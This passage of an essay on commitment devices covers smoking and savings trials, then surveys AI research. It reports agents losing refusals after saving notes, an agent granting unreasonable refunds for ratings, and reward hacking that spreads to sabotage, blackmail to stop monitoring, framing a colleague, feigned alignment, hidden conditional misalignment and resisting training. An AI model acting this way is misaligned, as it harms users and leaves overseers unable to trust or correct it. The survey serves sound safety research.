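If dispositions are this unreliable, people who want to keep a commitment may need something outside themselves to hold them to it. Economists have tested this with commitment contracts, usually by choosing at random who is offered one, because people who volunteer for a contract are likely to be more determined than people who don't.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account where they could deposit money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back. Otherwise it went to charity.

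Only 11% of the smokers offered an account accepted. Smokers who got the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't get it. That is about 110 accounts and 30 additional passes per 1,000 offers. If the offer did nothing for the people who declined, about 27 in every 100 people who opened an account passed because of it.

Giné and colleagues tested the smokers again at 12 months, without warning, and still found the effect. A smoker might pass a scheduled test by abstaining briefly beforehand, so the surprise test is better evidence that people had quit. It also came six months after they had recovered or lost their deposits, when the contract no longer penalized smoking. The penalty had kept people from smoking while something about them changed.

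It is less clear what changed in these smokers. Their craving for nicotine may have faded, they may have lost the habit of lighting up, or they may have started to think of themselves as non-smokers. Their values need not have changed, since people who put down money to quit presumably already wanted to. Self-modification seems to have supported their commitment by removing the temptation it was meant to counter.

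A contract can also make people worse off. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines and randomly offered some of them a new savings account with fixed regular instalments. Clients chose their own savings goal, schedule and penalty for default. If they fell three or more deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty.

On average, the offer increased savings by a large amount. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that the effect was roughly three times that of a more conventional account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many of them had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

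An example with invented numbers shows how a little self-knowledge can be worse than none. A woman expects that skipping her deposits will sometimes be worth 40 pesos to her, so she picks a penalty of 50. When the time comes, skipping is worth 60, so she skips and pays the penalty. She comes out 10 ahead at that moment, but she has no savings and is 50 pesos poorer than if she had never signed up. If she had known herself better, she would have set the penalty at 70 and kept saving, and if she had foreseen no temptation, she would not have signed up and would have paid no penalty.

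Gandhi faced the same difficulty in choosing what to leave with his friend. Not every default is necessarily this kind of failure. Someone on a low income might stop saving because she fell ill or lost her job, even though she still wants to save as much as before. A stiffer penalty would then only make her poorer.

Removing an option avoids the problem of setting a penalty. In another trial in the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank clients an account that locked their money until they reached a goal they had chosen, and 28% of them opened one. After a year, the group offered the account had increased its savings at the bank by about 80% relative to the control group. Like Ulysses, the clients who opened an account had blocked a choice they might later want to make. But the account protected only the money they had already deposited, and further saving still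 depended on their resolve.

Take-up in these two trials is typical. In most studies of commitment contracts, between 10% and 30% of people accept the offer. The rest may not expect to need a contract, may not trust themselves to meet its terms, or may not want the goal enough. Trials of contracts can therefore show what happens when people are able to bind themselves, but little about how binding would work for the majority who decline. Those who accept often default. In a trial of HIV testing in Malawi by Laura Derksen and her co-authors, a substantial share of the people who chose to put down a deposit lost it.

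### Resolutions with no penalty

A New Year's resolution, unlike a smoker's contract, loses its force when the person stops caring about it. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to recruit people who want to commit, have half sign a contract and the other half make a resolution, and check both groups' results the same way.

The smoking trial comes close to this. Smokers who received no offer were free to resolve to quit, and no doubt some did. The 3 percentage points are therefore how much offering a contract raised the quit rate above what smokers manage by themselves. The increase is small mainly because so few of the smokers who were offered a contract signed one.

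People often say they keep resolutions that nothing enforces. Martin Oscarsson and his co-authors followed 1,066 people who had made New Year's resolutions, some of whom also received guidance from the researchers. A year later, 55% of those who replied said they had succeeded. This doesn't show that resolutions work better than the commitments John's clients made, although only 45% of those clients avoided default. The savers had to meet a bank's terms, whereas the people with resolutions judged their own success, and those who had failed may have been less likely to reply.

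Self-assessment is a particular problem when people have changed. Someone who resolved to run three times a week may decide by December that she meant to be more active, and count her walks to the shops. The nobleman who lowered his standard for being a real socialist passed his own test in the same way. A urine test or a bank statement can be checked against the original standard whatever the person now thinks of it, so an outside record is useful even when no penalty is attached.

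### Does keeping one promise make the next easier?

In the earlier example of an agent whose honesty depends on its record, keeping one promise made the agent more likely to keep the next. None of the trials above tests this. Each follows a single commitment, and those with a later follow-up measure the same behaviour again, so they don't show whether, for example, a smoker who stays off cigarettes also becomes better at keeping other promises.

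Observing that people who keep one promise tend to keep the next is not enough to show that keeping promises changes them, because keeping a promise is also evidence of what they were already like. Chen and Risen found the same problem in the free-choice experiment. Suppose that half of a population keep any promise with probability 0.82 and the other half with probability 0.38, and that nothing they do changes this. Overall they keep 60% of their promises. The reliable half make up about 68% of those who keep a first promise, but only about 23% of those who break it. As a result, 68% of the people who keep the first promise also keep the second, compared with 48% of those who break the first.

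These figures match those in the earlier example, where the agent's own acts changed how honest it was. Nobody could tell from the totals after two promises whether acts were changing people's honesty or only separating people who already differed in it.

A third promise would help a little in showing whether acts change people. If people never change, the order in which they kept and broke earlier promises makes no difference, and those who kept one and broke one will keep the third about 55% of the time. In the example where acts change the agent, the more recent act has more effect. People who kept the first promise and broke the second keep the third 54.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who did the reverse. Researchers would need thousands of people to detect a gap that small.

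Random assignment would be more efficient. Researchers could ask everyone to make the same promise and help a randomly chosen half keep it, perhaps with a reminder on the day. Months later, they could ask both halves to make a second, unrelated promise, this time without reminding anyone. If the half who had help kept the second promise more often, keeping the first would be the likely reason. The help would have to be modest, because someone who keeps a promise only for a large payment or because a researcher keeps calling may learn that she keeps promises when others make her.

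## Experiments on AI systems altered by their own outputs

Researchers can easily start two copies of an AI system from an identical state, vary only what happens to one of them, and compare the results, which they can't do with a person. These experiments usually study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that developers build from them by adding tools and memory.

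A language model produces text piece by piece, and billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine which piece is likely to come next. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. If someone deletes a conversation that nobody has saved or trained on, the next one begins with exactly the same system. Alkjash's claim that every act changes the agent is therefore false of many language models in ordinary use.

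### Context, notes and training

A model's outputs can alter what it does later. Each reply becomes part of the context, the text from which the model produces its next reply. An agent may also save notes, which its software adds to the context of later sessions. Finally, a developer can train the model on what it did, which changes its weights.

In Dai's notation, the context and notes are part of the input X, and the weights are part of the source code S. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) makes the same distinction between editing an agent's description of itself, which alters its instructions, and changing its weights, which alters whatever interprets those instructions. A model with frozen weights is about as close to fixed source code as any real agent gets, though its behaviour can still change a good deal. Perrier's result on identity under strong self-modification doesn't cover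 such a model.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with risky requests. Each model then debated another for ten rounds and answered again. Each pair of models covered 60 questions, with three runs. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%.

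The researchers also set tasks in which the model's choice of tool implied a position. After a debate, these choices changed in about 40% of cases for both models. GPT-5's actions shifted less than its stated views and Claude's shifted more, so anyone relying on either model's stated views would have misjudged how much its behavior had changed.

In a debate, much of the text comes from an opponent trying to change the model's answers, so debate doesn't test self-modification alone. The designers may also want the model to give way to a good argument. Reading had smaller effects than debate. Even after reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed its stated position in only 13.5% of cases, though Grok 4 changed its position in 27.2%.

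As a programming session gets longer, more of the context is the model's own work. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers long sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially from their usual assistant manner, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves. The drift began almost at once in some models and after tens of steps in others, while one model hardly changed. Replacing the long context with a summary, as agents often do to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift.

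### Lessons an agent writes for itself

The notes an agent saves in one session can change how it behaves in the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve by learning from their own work. One programming agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it had found. When the researchers asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that yielded working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

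The weights never changed, so removing the strategies would restore the original system. The experiment compared having notes with having none, so it can't show whether the agent's own lessons did more damage than the same amount of programming advice from someone else would have.

A customer-service simulation shows more clearly how a single act can change later behaviour. Shao and colleagues ran an agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Had the customer left a low rating, the same act might have made refunds less likely, as in the case of the liar who becomes scrupulous after being found out.

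The test had only ten questions, so it shows when the change happened more clearly than how large it was. For a larger test, the researchers wrote the histories themselves, covering 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, repeated whatever had succeeded before, at the expense of the user or the business. They never did so without the histories. This shows how models respond to a record of past success, but the models hadn't achieved those successes themselves.

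Agents can also save programs. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient. The tool did exactly what the earlier agent had decided, but in a situation that agent hadn't considered. An agent that saves a lesson or a tool without predicting its later effects is in much the same position as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent.

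### Restoring the old description

In April 2026, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original description of itself would undo the effects of changing it. The agent was built on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description calling for short, decisive answers, let the agent save notes from a series of exchanges, and then restored the original description while keeping the notes.

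The agent advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, gave each answer two scores from 1 to 7, one for how well it fitted the decisive style and one for how well it fitted the description in force at the time.

| Description in force | Saved notes | Decisive style | Fit with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
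| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The decisive description had raised the style score by 5 points. After Tallam restored the careful description, 3.4 of those points remained, or about two-thirds (3.4/5 = 0.68).

The notes came from exchanges in which users asked for speed and few caveats. One user told the agent to remember that momentum mattered more to the team than completeness. The restored agent may have been following these requests, in which case the edited description had little effect. To separate the two explanations, Tallam would have needed an agent that received the same requests but kept the careful description throughout. Erasing the notes as well would have recreated the first row of the table exactly, so nothing in the experiment was irreversible.

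Tallam calls the experiment preliminary and reports no repeated runs or margins of error. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a standard for agents moved from one underlying model to another, and it would suit this experiment too. A change counts only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged agent. A difference of 3.4 points on a 7-point scale might well meet that standard, but five answers per condition are too few to show that it does.

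Conversely, an agent can have a record of its persona in context without being reliably guided by it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that lost the standing instructions assigning its persona but still had the conversation expressing that persona in its context. After an ordinary greeting, it treated its user, Paul, as a third party and denied that it could talk to him through the chat service they were using. Sartre's gambler similarly remembers a resolution that no longer motivates him.

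*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their own moral rules. Twenty-five simulated characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, competed for water. Each had a permanent file recording its original values and a second file that it could rewrite after reflecting on its memories. Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

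A new boundary of this kind looks like a precommitment, but the instructions for reflection may have prompted such statements by asking each character to compare its two files and decide whether it had changed. Many characters also died before they could reflect. Ng and colleagues stress that a rewritten file doesn't show that the model has gained a lasting value or changed how it acts. The permanent file still preserves the original standard, which the nobleman lost when he lowered his own pass mark.

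### Training on exploits

Changes to a model's weights are the closest parallel to the brain changes alkjash describes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

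In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors reported that the effects can spread beyond the tasks used in training. They trained models on programming tasks with exploitable scoring. The models learned the exploits, and also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by copying in the tests' expected answers. Its instructions included hints about these exploits. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it ended up doing so nearly every time.

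Jose and Stastny then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it acted as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague to expand its own role. They combined these results with eight other measures into one score, where higher means worse behaviour. The models that learned the exploits scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misbehaviour rose as they learned the exploits, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned them.

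Even in training, some acts don't change the model. Jose and Stastny used a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose one attempt in four passes by cheating and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the cheating attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four pass by cheating, every score equals the average and training has nothing to reinforce. This is why Jose and Stastny's models stopped changing once they always cheated.

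Self-training can do harm without any exploit. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves programming problems and learned from solving them. All of the models became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In models tracked over 200 training steps, the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse of the refund-giving agent. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its starting rate.

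### Why permission changes the lesson

MacDiarmid and co-authors largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Jose and Stastny confirmed this. One of their instructions described reward hacking as aligned behaviour in this case, meaning that it was what the developers wanted. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but in the unrelated situations it behaved much like models that had never learned to.

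Most of a model's early training text presumably associates cheating with other bad conduct, so training that makes forbidden cheating more likely can make other bad conduct more likely too. If the instructions permit the exploit, a cooperative assistant would use it anyway, so the model's general character doesn't have to change. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studied models trained on supplied examples, similarly suggests that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising in context, which reduces the pressure on the model to behave that way everywhere. In the same way, the effect of missing a gym session depends on what the person takes it to mean.

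Replications have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny note that Satvik Golechha and co-authors found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested. Others have trained open models to exploit flawed scoring and seen little or no spread to unrelated behavior. How far the effect spreads evidently depends on the model and the training.

Instructions that permit bad behaviour during training may also hide a change instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained this way could seem well behaved until a prompt resembled those instructions. Mixing harmless examples into the training data had a similar result. When a fifth of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were harmful when the researchers asked for them in a format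 resembling code. A commitment could likewise seem intact in every situation tested and still fail in others.

### Own acts and supplied examples

Most of Dubiński and colleagues' models learned from examples that someone else had written, so their own acts did not change them. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, and each reinforcement makes the next exploit more likely.

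Training a model on supplied examples may affect it differently from training it on its own outputs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on the main measure of broad misbehaviour after learning from 6,000 supplied examples of exploiting tests, although an internal feature linked to toxic characters became more active. Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden misbehaviour was generally less common, but still present, when models learned from their own outputs under permissive instructions.

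Supplied examples can also start a change that the model's own acts continue. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that exploitation resurfaced during later reinforcement learning even when as few as 1% of the supplied examples contained exploits. The reinforcement learning then strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task.

### Does a stated commitment survive?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model keeps a commitment it made before its weights or memory were altered. Jose and Stastny came closest by testing whether a view instilled in advance could limit the effects of later training.

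The researchers first trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents, which said that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, and kept to it in debate and under hostile instructions. If holding this view had the same effect as being given permission to hack, learning to exploit the tests should have done little other harm.

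Instead, the four models with this preparation ended up worse than the five without it, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning began, because the documents had made the model more willing to interfere with monitoring. But its behaviour worsened considerably after that. An explicit instruction during training still helped, though one version of it worked unreliably on these models.

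Other documents, which linked reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, worked as intended. The original model didn't make that connection. After learning to exploit the tests, the model gave more answers that judged acts by their consequences. Jose and Stastny suggest that such training can add an association more easily than override one the model already has. They tested one model and one set of tasks, and their documents were a tiny fraction of the text a model first learns from.

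A view about what is acceptable isn't a promise, and the model didn't choose to adopt it. But the result matters for promises because the model's statements before the reinforcement learning poorly predicted what that training would do to it. Parfit's driver faces the same limit, since she can read in the traveller's face only what he is disposed to do now.

Researchers could test this directly by having a model commit to reporting any flaw it finds in a scoring program, and confirming that it does so. They could then train some copies on tasks that reward staying silent and others on tasks where silence doesn't affect the reward. Later they would give all the copies a flawed program, reminding them of the commitment in only some trials. If the copies that had learned to stay silent reported the flaw only when reminded, their reporting would depend on an outside record. There is some evidence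 that models may act to avoid being changed by training, so the test would also have to detect copies that only appeared to adapt.

### Changed behaviour and changed values

These systems show that an agent's actions can alter it even if it has no brain and its code stays the same. The programming agent had the same weights before and after it saved its strategies. Unlike a UDT agent, it hadn't chosen in advance how to respond to those saved strategies, so its fixed weights didn't ensure that it would keep refusing.

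Researchers measured changes in behaviour, which several kinds of underlying change could produce. The agent that gave refunds may have wanted satisfied customers all along and drawn the wrong conclusion from one high rating. If so, explaining the mistake should stop the refunds. If it kept giving them when it knew that they pleased nobody and earned it nothing, a change in values would be more plausible. In the 40 cases with invented histories, Shao and colleagues told the models to treat the memories as references and decide for themselves. Harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, which suggests that part of the problem was that the models deferred too much to the memories.

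Someone who has stopped exercising can say whether they would be grateful to a friend who dragged them to the gym. A model can answer the same sort of question, but its answer is also an output, which training can change without changing its conduct to match, as happened with Jose and Stastny's models. The model's original values may also be unclear, since some of Dubiński and colleagues' models gave harmless or harmful advice depending on whether the answer had to look like code.
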